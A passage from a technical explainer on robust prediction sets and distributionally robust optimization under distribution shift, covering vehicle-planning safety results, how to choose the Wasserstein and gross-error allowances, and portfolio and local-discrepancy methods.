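| Calibration errors | Extra allowance for shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From one fixed environment | None | Frequent safety violations without replanning |
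| Generated for current conditions | None | Some safety violations without replanning |
| Generated for current conditions | Estimated from test data | Near-perfect safety, target coverage in all ten |
| Generated for current conditions | From a formula for the diffusion model's error | Near-perfect safety, target coverage in all ten |

When the vehicle replanned at every step, collisions became rarer even for the unprotected versions, and even where the regions missed the obstacles more often than intended. Safe replanning runs are therefore only partial evidence that the regions work. With 500 to 1,000 generated errors, each step took less than half a second to compute, compared with 42 milliseconds for planning alone.

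These experiments use only the W∞ ball, so they make no allowance for gross errors such as an obstacle that suddenly turns round. The formula for the diffusion model's error bounds the root mean square distance between coupled draws. This does not by itself bound W∞, because a rare large error hardly changes an average. It does give the two parameters of a ball that allows for both small shifts and gross errors. For example, if the root mean square distance is 0.02, Markov's inequality shows that some coupling keeps the draws within 0.1 of each other except with probability at most 0.02²/0.1² = 0.04.

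The guarantee also assumes that the planner can always find an admissible path and that obstacles do not react to the vehicle. In real traffic, reactions to the vehicle could cause the shift it has to allow for. Rahaman and colleagues leave these reactions for later work.

### Choosing the allowances

The best source for ε and ρ is knowledge of how the records are produced. Rounding each value to the nearest hundredth gives ε = 0.005. Checking a sample of the records against their originals gives ρ, which Hampel's examples suggest can easily reach 5–10%. For many shifts no such source exists, and Rahaman and colleagues state that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. One can then treat the allowances as safety margins and adjust them by experience, as engineers do in control systems.

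Given a sample from the new conditions, the flow computation for two samples gives the smallest ρ for every ε. For the shopkeeper's two weeks of five records, the smallest ρ is 0.2 at ε = 0.05 and 0 at ε = 0.3. Both pairs describe the same change, and the decision determines which is more useful. For an expected loss with L = M = 1, the first pair limits the error to 0.25 and the second to 0.30. For a 0.9-quantile, the first pair is useless because ρ exceeds 0.1, while the second raises the quantile by 0.3.

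The relative effect of the two allowances also depends on how the scores are distributed. Under the uniform distribution, adding 0.01 to either ρ or ε raises the worst 0.9-quantile by the same amount. If scores are normal with standard deviation 1, adding 0.01 to ρ raises it by 0.059, compared with 0.01 for ε, because scores are sparse near the threshold.

Five records per week are too few to distinguish a real change from chance, and decision-makers often lack larger samples of labelled data from new conditions. For conditions without any data, Rahaman and colleagues pool data from the most similar conditions they have seen. This works as long as the shift changes gradually from one set of conditions to the next.

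Validation, which Bennouna and Van Parys used for their portfolios, needs no outside data. It can show that a setting copes with the kinds of change that occurred during the recorded period. But it cannot detect a fault shared by every record, because the validation records have it too. For example, a shopkeeper whose till rounds all sales up cannot discover this by comparing one set of rounded records with another.

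For expected losses, the user must also guess a third number, the largest possible loss. The worst-case average includes ρ times this number, so with ρ = 0.02, raising the largest possible loss from 1 to 100 adds about 2 to a worst-case average of 0.525. In their portfolio experiment, Bennouna and Van Parys limited the possible returns to within ε of those on record. This prevents imaginary disasters from making the method too cautious, but it also excludes any crash much deeper than those in the previous 90 days.

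*Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) divides the outcomes into regions and limits the movement of mass in each region separately. A single global limit allows all the movement to occur in the region that matters most to the decision. In the paper's simulations, the local limits can lead to better decisions than an ordinary Wasserstein ball, but the method requires choosing the regions and a limit for each.

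A wrong guess about ε or ρ has a limited effect on a prediction set's coverage. If the true share of gross errors, ρ, is 4% and the shopkeeper allowed for 2%, her coverage falls from 90% to 88% at worst. If the scores have a density of at most c, underestimating ε by 0.01 lowers coverage by at most another 0.01c. The same mistake about ρ can raise an expected loss by 2% of the largest possible loss.
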